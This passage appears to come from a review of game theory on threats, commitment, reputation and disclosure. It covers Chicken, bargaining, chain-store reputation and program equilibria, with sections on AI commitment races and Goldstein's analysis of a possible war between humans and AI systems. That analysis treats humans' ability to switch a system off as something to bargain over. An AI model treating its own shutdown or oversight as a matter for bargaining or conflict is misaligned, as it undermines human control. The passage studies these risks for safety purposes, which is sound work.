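| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 6.25% | 0.094 |
| 4.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.045 |
| 49.5 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.005 |

Once *L* is above 0.5, expected harm falls as the threats become more severe, because both sides become more cautious as the stakes rise. Raising *L* from 4.5 to 49.5 makes the threats eleven times as destructive but a clash a hundred times rarer. A deterrer that threatens many targets cannot count on this effect, because some of them may commit violations however severe the punishment.

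The result depends on each side knowing how destructive a clash would be and how often the other commits, and adjusting its own behaviour to match. If both kept committing one time in ten after *L* had risen to 49.5, they would still clash 1% of the time, and expected harm would rise from 0.045 to 0.495.

A few stubborn agents are enough to make expected harm rise again once *L* is large enough. Suppose one agent in a hundred commits no matter what. Until *L* reaches 49.5, the others can make up for this by committing less often. Beyond that point the others never commit, but two stubborn agents still meet once in ten thousand encounters. When *L* is 499.5, expected harm is back up to 0.05, ten times its level at 49.5.

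### Why bargainers commit to demands that clash

Rational agents may risk a clash rather than negotiate because they do not know beforehand how well their commitments will hold, according to *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982). In Crawford's model, two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each learns how much it would lose by backing down and then decides whether to do so. Each may start with an aggressive demand in the hope that it will have much to lose by backing down and its opponent will have little. If both have much to lose, neither backs down.

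A simplified version shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose each bargainer can try to commit itself to demanding the whole of a prize worth 1, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If both succeed, both get nothing. If only one succeeds, it takes everything, and if neither does, they split the prize. Trying raises a bargainer's expected payoff from 1/2 to (1 + *q*)/2 if the opponent does not try, and from (1 − *q*)/2 to (1 − *q*²)/2 if the opponent does. Trying is better either way, so both try. If attempts succeed half the time, a quarter of negotiations fail, and each side can expect 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it would get if nobody could commit.

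Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached this result in 2008 in a more general model, in which attempting to commit slightly reduces a bargainer's payoff. If attempts can fail, and bargainers repeatedly discard strategies that are worse whatever the opponent does, the only remaining outcome is a clash with probability *q*². If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain. One side gets everything in two of them, and a clash is very likely in the third. An agent whose opponent is certain to be committed gains nothing by committing too, so it does better to yield without trying. If the opponent's attempt has a small chance of failing, the agent has a reason to attempt commitment as well, which removes the two peaceful outcomes.

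These bargainers lose only the prize when they clash. If each also lost *L*, trying to commit would still be better whatever the opponent did, as long as *q* was below 1/(1 + 2*L*), the same threshold as in the game of Chicken. With *L* at 4.5, both sides would always try if their attempts succeeded less than 10% of the time. If attempts were more reliable than that, both sides could try less often, so that each still ended up committed 10% of the time. Destructive threats therefore restrain bargainers more when their means of commitment are reliable.

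The prediction of frequent clashes also depends on when and how bargainers can commit. Ellingsen and Miettinen's earlier model allowed commitments only before negotiations began, as *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes. Their later paper, *Tough negotiations* (2014), lets commitments wear off at random and lets uncommitted negotiators make new ones. Bargaining then becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give way. Delay is milder than a permanent loss, but this is little help to a target if the threatener inflicts irreversible harm at the first refusal.

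When everyone knows what each side would lose by backing down, models generally predict an efficient agreement, and commitments affect only who gets how much. Dutta also finds, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. Adding parties can help or hurt efficiency, depending on how they decide. According to *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. If everyone has to agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are reliable enough and there are few enough parties.

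People in laboratory experiments have done better than the pessimistic models suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of players divided 12 euros. In one version, both players simultaneously committed to a minimum share before one proposed a division. If their minimums were incompatible, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Most players committed to about half, and in late rounds almost no money was lost. Without commitments, responders continued to reject many low offers. But these commitments were certain to bind, and an equal split was an obvious point of agreement. Agents with unreliable commitments, or with different ideas of what is fair, might do much worse.

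### Commitment races

If the agent that commits first can make the other yield, each has reason to hurry. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger of this in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*. An agent that thinks for longer may learn that its opponent has already committed, in which case its best choice is to give in. It may therefore want to commit before it has learned much about its opponent, or even before it has thought through the consequences. If both agents do this, they can bind themselves to incompatible demands that a little more thought would have shown to be a mistake. Kokotajlo worried that AI systems might do this early on, before they were wise enough to see the danger.

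One objection is that committing quickly gains nothing unless the opponent learns of the commitment, or predicts it, in time to respond. Also, in the game of Chicken with *L* at 49.5, committing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side has already committed is below 1%. An agent that knows it is in a race should usually put the chance higher than that, and wait. The objection is weaker for agents that have not yet worked out how bad a clash would be for them, the agents Kokotajlo worried about.

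Another objection is that a sensible agent need not reward its opponent for committing early. Clifton points to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, for bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness. An agent accepts a greedy demand just rarely enough that the demand earns less than a fair one would. If the agent thinks an equal split is fair and its opponent has committed to demanding 0.8, it accepts slightly less than 62.5% of the time. The opponent can then expect slightly less than 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, so it would have done better to ask for half, however early it committed.

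This policy removes the reason to race only for opponents that anticipate it. If an opponent commits to demanding 0.8 anyway, the agent refuses more than a third of the time and suffers the harm. Honest disagreement about fairness also leads to refusals. If each side thinks it deserves 0.55, each will refuse the other's demand for 0.55 about 18% of the time. Clifton suggests that agents could reduce such losses by committing in advance to bargain again if their first commitments turn out to be incompatible.

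### Clashes outside equilibrium

The calculation for the game of Chicken assumed that each side was right about how often the other commits. Any Nash equilibrium requires this, but Clifton points out that rational agents can be wrong about it. A rational agent does whatever is best given its beliefs, and its beliefs about another agent's strategy can be reasonable but false.

Suppose *L* is 4.5 and each side thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will commit. Each side then expects 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725 from committing and only 0.475 from staying uncommitted, so both commit and both lose 4.5. No equilibrium has both sides certain to commit, because either would rather have yielded if it had known that the other would commit. An analysis limited to equilibria would put the chance of a clash at 1% at most, but these two agents are certain to clash.

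How often such clashes happen depends on how agents form their beliefs, which the payoffs do not determine. More destructive threats make agents more careful. When *L* is 49.5, an agent that sees a 5% chance of meeting a committed opponent will not commit. But if two agents are each more than 99% sure that the other will yield, both will commit, and each will lose eleven times as much. Agents that deal with many similar opponents can correct their guesses from experience, but two agents that meet only once, over threats that could ruin them both, have no such chance to learn.

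## Reputation: harming one target to deter the next

A deterrer in a single encounter gains nothing by inflicting harm after its threat has failed, unless it has bound itself to do so or enjoys revenge. But if other targets are watching, it may gain a good deal by punishing one to show later ones what to expect. Its reputation is what others infer about its type from its past actions. In the threat game, a punishment loses the deterrer 1 and each target that gives way brings it 4, so getting one later target to give way would make up for four punishments. Game theorists at first could not justify this reasoning for fully rational agents, even though it sounds like common sense.

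### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten, who had also devised the kidnapping model, described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one challenger decides whether to open a competing shop. The challengers decide in turn, and each sees what happened to those before it. When a challenger enters, the store can either share the market or fight a price war.

The store has the same payoffs as in the threat game: 4 if a challenger stays out, 0 if the store gives way and −1 if it fights. A challenger gets 0 by staying out, 0.5 if the store gives way and −0.5 if it fights. Everyone knows these payoffs.

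The store will not fight the last challenger, because there are no later challengers to deter. The last challenger knows this and enters, whatever the store did before. Fighting the 19th challenger therefore can't keep the 20th out, so the store gives way to the 19th as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier challenger. All 20 challengers enter and the store earns nothing, although it would earn 68 if it could deter the first 17. As Milgrom and Roberts (1981) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, this argument implies that a challenger that had watched the store fight every earlier rival would still be certain that the store would give way this time.

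Selten found no flaw in this reasoning, but said he would fight the early challengers if he played the game himself. He concluded that people do not always act on the conclusions of careful reasoning. Rosenthal proposed that players treat such games as ordinary decision problems and estimate how others are likely to respond. The store might then reasonably expect a fight to frighten challengers. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, considered that solution incomplete because it assumes the challengers' response, and they set out to derive it.

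The paradox depends on a known last encounter. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series never ends, a store that fights every challenger can be in equilibrium even without private information. But a store that always gives way can also be in equilibrium, as can countless others in between, so the theory predicts very little in that case.

### A small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson kept the game's known end but assumed that only the store knows whether it is tough, meaning that it would rather fight than give way. Suppose the chance that it is tough is 10%.

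An ordinary store still gives way to the last challenger, but a tough one fights. So the last challenger enters unless it thinks the store is more than 50% likely to be tough.

With two challengers left, an ordinary store has a reason to fight, since giving way would show that it was ordinary and lead the last challenger to enter. But it cannot always fight, because the last challenger would then learn nothing from a fight, still think there was a 10% chance that the store was tough, and enter. It also cannot always give way, because a fight would then prove that a store was tough, and an ordinary store would profit by fighting.

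In equilibrium, an ordinary store fights the second-to-last challenger one time in nine. Out of 100 stores, the 10 tough ones and 10 of the 90 ordinary ones fight, so after seeing a fight, the last challenger thinks there is a 50% chance that the store is tough. At those odds it is indifferent about entering, and it stays out one time in four. An ordinary store gains 4 when the last challenger stays out, so its average gain is 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same amount it lost by fighting.

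So the second-to-last challenger faces a 20% chance of a fight, which is too low to deter it. The chance doubles with each earlier challenger, until an ordinary store is certain to fight.

| Challengers left, including this one | Chance of toughness needed to deter | Chance of a fight if toughness stands at 10% | Challenger's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | Enter |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | Enter |
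| 3 | 12.5% | 40% | Enter |
| 4 | 6.25% | 80% | Stay out |
| 5 or more | 3.1% or less | 100% | Stay out |

In general, a challenger stays out if the chance that the deterrer is tough exceeds *b*<sup>*n*</sup>. *n* is the number of encounters left, including the challenger's own, and *b* is the chance of a fight at which entering and staying out are equally good for the challenger. In this example, *b* is 0.5. With 20 challengers, the first 17 stay out.

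Even a very small chance that the deterrer is tough can keep challengers out if enough encounters remain. If that chance were one in a thousand, challengers would stay out as long as ten or more encounters remained. If it were one in a million, they would stay out as long as 20 or more remained.

Milgrom and Roberts reached the same result in a model where challengers differ in what else they could do and stores differ in how much they lose by fighting. The challengers also see a small chance that the store fights everyone as a fixed rule. Milgrom and Roberts thought such doubts natural, since the store might be playing a larger game, might already have committed itself, or might not reason as game theorists do. If challengers also see a small chance that the store never fights, one of them is more likely to test it early.

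### How often the deterrer has to punish

In the worked example, the store would certainly fight any of the first 16 challengers and would probably fight the 17th. They know this, so none of them enters. Fights can occur only in the last three encounters, and the expected number is about 0.63. With 200 challengers, the first 197 stay out and the expected number is still 0.63. So reputation makes a threat credible, but by itself it almost never leads a deterrer to carry one out.

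Milgrom and Roberts also derived a limit on how many times a deterrer would have to fight. Suppose challengers enter only if they think the store is at least 75% likely to give way. They then think a fight is at most 25% likely, so each fight at least quadruples the estimated chance that the store always fights. An estimate that starts at one in a thousand can quadruple only four times without exceeding 100%, so a store that fights every challenger will face at most four, however long the series. The limit is nine if the estimate starts at one in a million, and 14 if it starts at one in a billion.

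The limit disappears if some challengers would enter even when certain of a fight. Suppose 5% of challengers are like this. In the first 17 encounters the store can expect to meet 0.05 × 17 = 0.85 of them, and it will punish nearly every one. Giving way to the first would save it 1, but would reveal its type and lose it about 60 in later encounters. With 200 challengers, it can expect to meet about ten undeterrable ones before the last three encounters. The harm now grows in proportion to the length of the series, and it falls on targets whose behaviour the deterrer cannot change but whom it punishes to deter later challengers.

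A deterrer will accept heavy losses to keep such a reputation. Let *u* be the share of undeterrable challengers, and let *ρ* be how much the deterrer values a payoff in the next encounter compared with the same payoff now. Milgrom and Roberts's condition implies that, with a long series ahead, it will punish as long as each punishment loses it less than

4*ρ*(1 − *u*)/(1 − *ρ*(1 − *u*)).

With *ρ* at 0.9 and *u* at 5%, the limit is about 24, six times what the deterrer gains from one successful threat. If half the challengers were undeterrable, the limit would fall to about 3.3. A deterrer that loses 1 by punishing would stop only when *u* passed 78%, because too few challengers would then be left to deter. Below that point, it punishes more often as the share of undeterrable challengers rises.

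### When both sides have a reputation to guard

A challenger that will meet the same deterrer again may also want a reputation, in its case for being unstoppable, and then neither side will want to back down first.

Kreps and Wilson analysed this as a long contest between one store and one challenger, each of which might be a type that never gives in. A side that gives in reveals that it is ordinary and loses most of what it could have gained in the rest of the contest. If the payoffs are as before and each side has a 10% chance of being the type that never gives in, the challenger, which has less at stake, gives in immediately 82% of the time. Otherwise the two fight, and ordinary types on both sides may continue for up to 90% of the contest. The fighting depends on both sides expecting to meet again, because an ordinary challenger that appeared only once would have little reason to bluff.

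Bargaining can also turn into a war of attrition. In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), two sides divide a prize, and each may be a stubborn type that insists on a certain share and never accepts less. Ordinary bargainers imitate the stubborn type because if one side shows that it is willing to compromise, the other can hold out for its full demand.

Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives simple formulas for how long the wait lasts. Suppose each side demands 0.75, has a 10% chance of being stubborn, and loses value at a rate of 10% a month by waiting. Conceding now would give a bargainer 0.25. Waiting another month reduces this by about 0.025, so waiting must bring an equal expected gain. If the opponent concedes, the bargainer gets 0.5 more, so a 5% monthly chance of that is just enough. In equilibrium, each side therefore concedes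 at a rate of 5% a month.

About 30% of these disputes last more than a year. If neither side has conceded after 46 months, both must be stubborn, and they never agree. This happens only one time in a hundred, but the delays alone cause large losses. An ordinary bargainer can expect only a quarter of the prize, half of what an equal split at the start would have given it, so more than half of the prize is lost on average. If the harm from a carried-out threat builds up over time, as in a strike or a siege, most of the harm can come from disputes that the two sides eventually settle.

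Making stubborn types rarer does not help if 0.75 is the only posture to imitate. When their share falls from 10% to one in a thousand, an ordinary bargainer still expects 0.25, and the longest possible wait triples. Rarity does help when bargainers can choose among many postures, because a more moderate demand then gives an advantage. Suppose one side demands 0.6 and the other 0.75. The side demanding 0.75 has to concede immediately 58% of the time if stubborn types make up 10% of each population, and 92% of the time if they make up one in a thousand. Abreu and Gul proved that as stubborn types become vanishingly rare, delay disappears and two equally patient sides each get about half. They contrast this with a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel in which delay persists, so the result depends on which postures are available.

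### Reputation in the laboratory

Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt tested the Kreps-Wilson model in 1988, using a reputation for honesty instead of toughness. Eight lenders decided in turn whether to lend to the same borrower. A lender got 10 by not lending, gained 40 if the borrower repaid and lost 100 if the borrower did not. One borrower in three earned more by repaying, while the others earned more by keeping the money. In theory, these dishonest borrowers should repay at first to keep the loans coming, then start to cheat towards the end.

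With practice, the players came to behave much like this. But lenders were more trusting than the stated odds justified, as though they thought a further 17% of borrowers would repay even though their payoffs favoured cheating. Camerer and Weigelt called this a "homemade" prior, a belief that players bring to the laboratory.

*On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, by Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), tested threats directly. One monopolist faced a different challenger in each of eight periods. In any one period, weak monopolists earned more by giving way, while strong ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought early challengers, as the theory of reputation suggests. But they also fought in sessions where the experimenters had included no strong monopolists, when Selten's induction implies they never should. Doubts about other players' motives that the players brought to the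 experiment themselves would explain this.

The results also suggest that building a reputation causes more harm than the theory predicts. In the Kreps-Wilson equilibrium, early challengers usually stay out because they expect a fight. In the experiment, some challengers entered early and weak monopolists fought them, so these monopolists were building reputations by carrying out threats. Jung and colleagues rejected several of the model's predictions.

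Learning may account for part of the gap. In *Classroom Expernomics* (Seiver, Kleit and Hoaas 1995), Andrew Kleit describes a simplified version he ran with students. In the first round, nearly all challengers entered immediately, and nearly all the weak monopolists gave way and then faced more challengers. By the second round, about half the students had realised that giving way would reveal their weakness, and fought. By the third, most players had worked out the whole argument, including why an early challenger should stay out. This is a teacher's impression from his classes, but it suggests that fights are most common when deterrers understand the value of a reputation and challengers do not yet.

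Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation: Experimental Evidence*, tested Abreu and Gul's theory and found that people imitate stubborn bargainers when the experimenters introduce some. All these experiments give players very few options. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) think this severely limits what we can learn about real markets from Jung and colleagues' results, because a real firm can cut its prices a little instead of having to choose between a price war and no response.

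### Governments and separatists

Governments rarely face a series of identical challengers, but a state with several restless regions comes close. In *Building Reputation* (2006), the political scientist Barbara Walter asked why governments negotiate with some separatist movements and fight others, even over land that seems worth less than the war. Using data on self-determination movements from 1940 to 2000, she found that a government was less likely to make concessions when the country had more ethnic groups that might make demands later, and when the land those groups might claim was more valuable. The chain-store models imply this, because a reputation is worth more to a deterrer that can use it more often.

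In a companion article, Walter found that ethnic groups were more likely to seek self-determination if their government had already given in to another group. Fighting the first group can deter others only if they respond to how the government treated it.

The evidence is limited because countries with many ethnic groups differ from others in many ways, and a government may fight because it values the land highly, whoever is watching. The simplest model also can't explain why separatists didn't stay quiet if they could see that the government had good reason to make an example of them. Some may have cared so much about independence that they would fight regardless, like the 5% in the worked example. Others may have misjudged the government or had a reputation of their own to protect.

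### Do observers learn from past conduct?

Many political scientists doubt that states acquire reputations in this way. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people explain an adversary's behaviour by its character mainly when they dislike what it did. They conclude that an adversary is resolute when it stands firm, but if it backs down they credit circumstances, such as their own superior strength. An adversary would then seldom get a reputation for weakness, so a deterrer would have little to fear from relenting.

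If Mercer is right, the models lose the incentive that drives their results. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a deterrer that gives way once can never restore its reputation, which is why it fights so readily. They admitted that they had made reputations easy to destroy, and that a reputation seems more powerful the more fragile it is.

Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion from government records in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the opponent's present power and interests, and pay little attention to its past behavior. Between 1958 and 1961, Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers over Berlin and let them pass. Yet American and British leaders took his later threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

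One reply is that records of crises understate the effect of reputation, because much of that effect is on who gets challenged in the first place. By the time a crisis begins, both sides have already taken the past into account. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) with data on many disputes. They found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than states that had stood firm.

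Another reply is that, in the models, a fight carries no information when ordinary and tough deterrers would both fight. In the worked example, the estimated chance that the deterrer is tough stays at 10% after any fight in the first 16 encounters, and changes only if the deterrer backs down. So an observer who learns nothing from a fight may be reasoning correctly, and the deterrer would still have been wrong to back down. This does not explain Khrushchev's case, since he did back down. The two bodies of evidence are compatible if past conduct affects the decision to start a dispute more than the judgements leaders make once they are in one.

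Even if the sceptics were entirely right, deterrers who believed otherwise would inflict harm to protect their reputations. In March 1965 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, listed American aims in Vietnam and gave 70% of the weight to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor. If observers would have drawn no conclusions from a withdrawal, that part of the case for the war was a mistake.

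### When the motive disappears

A deterrer has no reputational reason to punish when nobody else will find out. A secret punishment may satisfy a vengeful deterrer, but it cannot deter later targets. A public punishment also cannot deter them if they think their own situation is too different for it to indicate how they would be treated.

The motive also weakens as the series nears its end, and it disappears in the last encounter. A deterrer that cares little about the future behaves as though every encounter were the last. With the payoffs in the worked example, an ordinary store would give way to the first challenger if it valued a payoff in the next encounter at less than a fifth of the same payoff now.

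Finally, a deterrer has no reputation to protect if everyone knows its type, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Agents that could inspect each other's workings might know each other's types, but without the further levels of knowledge, a deterrer may still have reason to fight. Milgrom and Roberts give an example. Suppose a deterrer is not tough and the first of two challengers knows it. The second is equally likely to know it or to be unsure, and the deterrer cannot tell which. Fighting the first challenger would lose the deterrer 0.2, but it would also keep an unsure second challenger out, which is worth 1. The deterrer can therefore expect to gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by fighting. So the first challenger stays out, even though it knows that the deterrer would give way if there were no second challenger.

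## Whether disclosure and binding agreements would end carried-out threats

Most of the harm described so far happens because agents cannot prove something about themselves or bind themselves to a settlement. Agents that could do both at will might never need to carry out a threat. Clifton gives this as a reason for optimism about conflict between highly capable AI systems. Such a system could let a rival inspect a copy of it, and two rivals could jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Theorists disagree about how much of the problem these abilities would remove.

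### When silence gives a secret away

An agent that can prove how strong it is may have to do so. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published the argument for this in separate papers in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, all equally likely. Only the state knows its chance, but it can prove it by admitting inspectors. War would do each side damage worth 0.12 of the disputed territory, and the opponent offers the state a share equal to its best estimate of the state's chance of winning.

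If no state admits inspectors, the offer is 0.5. A state with a 0.8 chance of winning turns this down, because war is worth 0.68 to it, so a quarter of these disputes end in war. That state would do better to admit inspectors and get 0.8. Once the strongest states do so, the average among the rest falls to 0.4, and a state with a chance of 0.6 gains by admitting them too. The average then falls to 0.3, and states with a chance of 0.4 follow. Only the weakest states still refuse inspection, so refusing reveals that they are weak. Every state then gets a share equal to its chance of winning, and no dispute ends in war.

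This works because a weak state can boast but cannot fake the inspection. It also requires that the party offering the proof gain from it. In the earlier illustration, where a threatener makes one final demand, a target that would lose 0.1 from the harm refuses to pay 0.4 and loses 0.1. If it proved how little it would lose, the threatener would demand 0.1, and the target would lose the same amount by paying. Only the threatener would benefit, so the target would have no reason to go to any trouble to provide the proof.

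### Programs that read each other

Disclosure does not help agents that already know everything about each other but still cannot trust each other. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

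In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit computer programs that can read each other's source code. If both submit a program that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by changing. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Each program makes a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other agent has bound itself to do its part.

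Adam Kalai and colleagues generalised the idea in 2010. By Clifton's summary, their result covers agents that know each other's payoffs, can make conditional commitments and can use a shared lottery. For such agents, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium outcome if it gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

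Binding agreements would remove the commitment problems described earlier. The rising state that wanted to give up this year's prize and three-quarters of next year's could bind itself to do so if its declining rival bound itself not to attack, and both would do better than if they fought. Two claimants to a holy site could bind themselves to accept the result of drawing lots.

### Disclosing only to an agent that has bound itself

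Kalai's result assumes that the agents have no private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends it to agents with private information, including some that would refuse to disclose any of it unconditionally.

In one example, a country has an army that may be weak or strong and a vulnerable spot in one of two places. Its opponent would gain from a sneak attack on the vulnerable spot but would lose more by attacking the wrong place, so it will not attack without knowing where the spot is. Inspectors who came to measure the army would also find the vulnerable spot.

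The example adapts Slantchev and Tarar's model, and the earlier numbers for that model show why the country might prefer war to inspection. With strong and weak countries equally likely, the opponent does best by offering 0.15, which only a weak country accepts. A strong country could admit inspectors and get an offer of 0.65, but if the sneak attack then reduced its payoff by 0.2, it would end up with 0.45. It can expect 0.65 from war, so it keeps its secret and fights.

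Conditional disclosure avoids this. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that can read the other side's device before doing anything else.
2. If the two devices match, the country's device discloses both its strength and its vulnerable spot. The opponent's device has already bound the opponent not to attack that spot.
3. The devices then divide the territory on terms that depend on what the country disclosed, for example 0.7 for a strong country and 0.2 for a weak one.
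4. If the other device is anything else, a device discloses nothing to it and carries out a punishment, which here is war.

Everyone gains, since a strong country gets 0.7 instead of 0.65, a weak one gets 0.2 instead of 0.15, and the opponent averages 0.55 instead of the 0.5 it would get from making the low offer. The device discloses a country's true strength, so a weak country cannot collect the strong country's share. The limit Fey and Ramsay found on peaceful bargaining therefore does not apply, because in their models only a battle could expose a false claim.

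DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that devices for disclosure and binding agreement can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. The others must keep their private information from the agent they are punishing, because an agent that had learned it might be able to escape the punishment.

A further difficulty is that if each program discloses only after checking that the other would disclose, neither ever finishes checking. The solution builds on Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 idea of a program that cooperates unconditionally with some small probability and otherwise does whatever its counterpart would do against it. The chain of simulations then has to end eventually. The unconditional cooperation makes the programs slightly exploitable. If it happens 1% of the time, an agent could gain at most about 2% of the game's largest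 payoff by cheating. In return, the programs no longer have to be identical to cooperate.

Such programs would still be hard to use. An agent has to show that the code it has shared is the code that controls it. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes two robots playing the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the other will press the button its program selects. Sharing the code may also expose the secrets that the agent wanted to disclose conditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box, where they can read each other in full but can report only what both devices allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything more.

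### What the tools would leave unsolved

The peaceful arrangement itself depends on a threat, because the two sides go to war if their devices do not match. If one side's device specified 0.7 for a strong country and the other's specified 0.66, they would fight even though both would prefer either division to war. The theorem establishes only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. It also covers many other equilibria, some of them wasteful, and does not specify which one the agents should choose.

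So the danger of clashing commitments remains, as Clifton argued. Agents could promise to drop a demand if they discovered a clash. But DiGiovanni points out in the 2026 research plan *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an opponent that foresaw this could safely demand more, which gives each agent a reason not to make the promise.

In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an agent that cannot yet make the sophisticated commitment it wants can refuse to learn about its opponent's commitments until it can. The opponent then has less reason to rush into a high demand, because the demand could not influence the agent. This is risky, since the opponent may also be refusing to learn about the agent's commitments.

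Clifton also doubts that the tools would be available in time. Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could inspect an opponent or design a more transparent successor. Even a system that could make itself transparent might hesitate if the work would slow it down while its rivals advanced. Some facts may also never be practical to disclose. If an opponent can learn how willing a civilisation is to fight only by simulating what it would do in many situations, and those simulations take a great deal of computation, the civilisation cannot offer a short proof instead.

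Some agents may also want peace too little for disclosure or binding agreements to help. Clifton thinks an agent is unlikely to care only about harming another. Milder spite is more plausible, and it narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to conflict. Training could produce spite by accident, for example if developers selected the systems that scored highest relative to their opponents. A system can raise its relative score by hurting a rival, even at some loss to itself.

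### How partial progress could increase harm

Perfect disclosure and perfect commitment might end most carried-out threats, but small improvements in either could make such threats more common. Clifton says that more credible commitments could embolden agents to make more threats, and cites internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. The threat game shows how this could happen.

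Suppose again that nine targets in ten would lose 4 by complying, that one in ten would lose 12, and that any of them would lose 10 if harmed. Suppose also that a threatener's attempt to bind itself sometimes fails. If it holds 30% of the time, a target loses 3 on average by refusing, so every target refuses. The threatener would gain nothing and sometimes have to inflict the harm, so it makes no threats. If the attempt holds half the time, a target loses 5 on average by refusing, so most targets comply. The threatener now threatens everyone, and 5% of targets suffer the harm. If the attempt always holds, 10% do. The harm disappears again only if the threatener can also tell the targets apart.

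Better disclosure can backfire in the same way. In the example of the inspectors, a quarter of disputes ended in war when no state could prove its strength. If one state in five can, the stronger of these states admit inspectors, so an uninspected state looks a little weaker and the offer to it falls from 0.5 to 0.478. A state with a 0.6 chance of winning can expect 0.48 from war. If it cannot prove its strength, it would have accepted 0.5 but will fight rather than accept 0.478. The share of disputes that end in war rises from 25% to 40%, and drops below 25% only when more than half of all states can prove their strength.

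These numbers are illustrative, and others would make partial progress look better. But they show that a peaceful end point does not guarantee that every step towards it reduces harm.

### Humans and AI systems

All the results about programs concern agents that can read each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) argues that humans and AI systems would be unusually bad at reading each other, and that private information and commitment problems would be especially severe between them. The paper is about AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly equal to humanity's. A system vastly stronger than humanity would lose so little by fighting that the bargaining model would hardly apply.

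Tests of AI capabilities do not show how likely either side would be to win a war between humans and AI systems, and no such war has ever happened to provide an estimate. Humans would also find it hard to tell how an AI system would pursue its goals by examining its internals. Disclosing its code to them might therefore prove little, and humans have no source code to disclose in return.

Goldstein acknowledges that unpredictability alone is not enough to cause a war, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way and still agree on the odds. The argument therefore depends on them disagreeing, which Goldstein expects because humans and AI systems would analyse evidence differently and many humans would assume that machines could never be serious opponents. If war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, humans who were certain of winning would refuse any settlement that gave them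 less than 80% of it. An AI system that put its own chances above 25% would then rather fight than accept the remaining 20%.

The commitment problem comes from growth in AI capabilities, because humans might fear that a system would abandon today's bargain once it became stronger. Powell's condition implies that sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous here than steady growth. Some of the things the two sides would bargain over are themselves sources of power, such as a system's permission to improve itself or humans' ability to switch it off. Goldstein also thinks a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human armies have often stopped at a coastline or spared cities because each side expected the other to do the same, but an AI system may have no cities or territory of its own.

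Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they grow, and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. A cap would address the commitment problem most directly, provided each side could verify that the other was complying.

### Refusing every threat

Even before its opponents become transparent, a target can adopt a policy of never giving in. A threatener that foresees the refusal then has no reason to threaten the target.

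A policy of never giving in does not deter threateners that cannot foresee the refusal, or that committed to their threats without checking how the target would respond. Suppose a target loses 4 by giving in and 10 if a threat is carried out. Suppose also that a fifth of threateners would threaten any target, while the rest would threaten only targets that give in. A target that always gives in loses 4 in every encounter. A target that never gives in suffers the harm in one encounter out of five, so it loses 2 on average. Refusing is therefore better for the target, even though it leads to carried-out threats. It remains better as long as fewer than 40% of threateners would threaten regardless. If the harm were 100 instead of 10, the limit would be 4%.

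Making threats without checking how each target will respond is worthwhile only if enough targets give in. With the payoffs of the threat game, if over four-fifths of targets were known to refuse, even threateners that could not tell targets apart would do better to stop. Each target that refuses therefore helps to protect the others, but it alone bears the harm if the threat against it is carried out.

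Threateners might also punish targets for adopting such policies. Baumann points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that they have a reason to, because a target that makes itself immune to threats leaves them worse off. The punishment would fall on the things the target really cares about.

### Redirecting the harm

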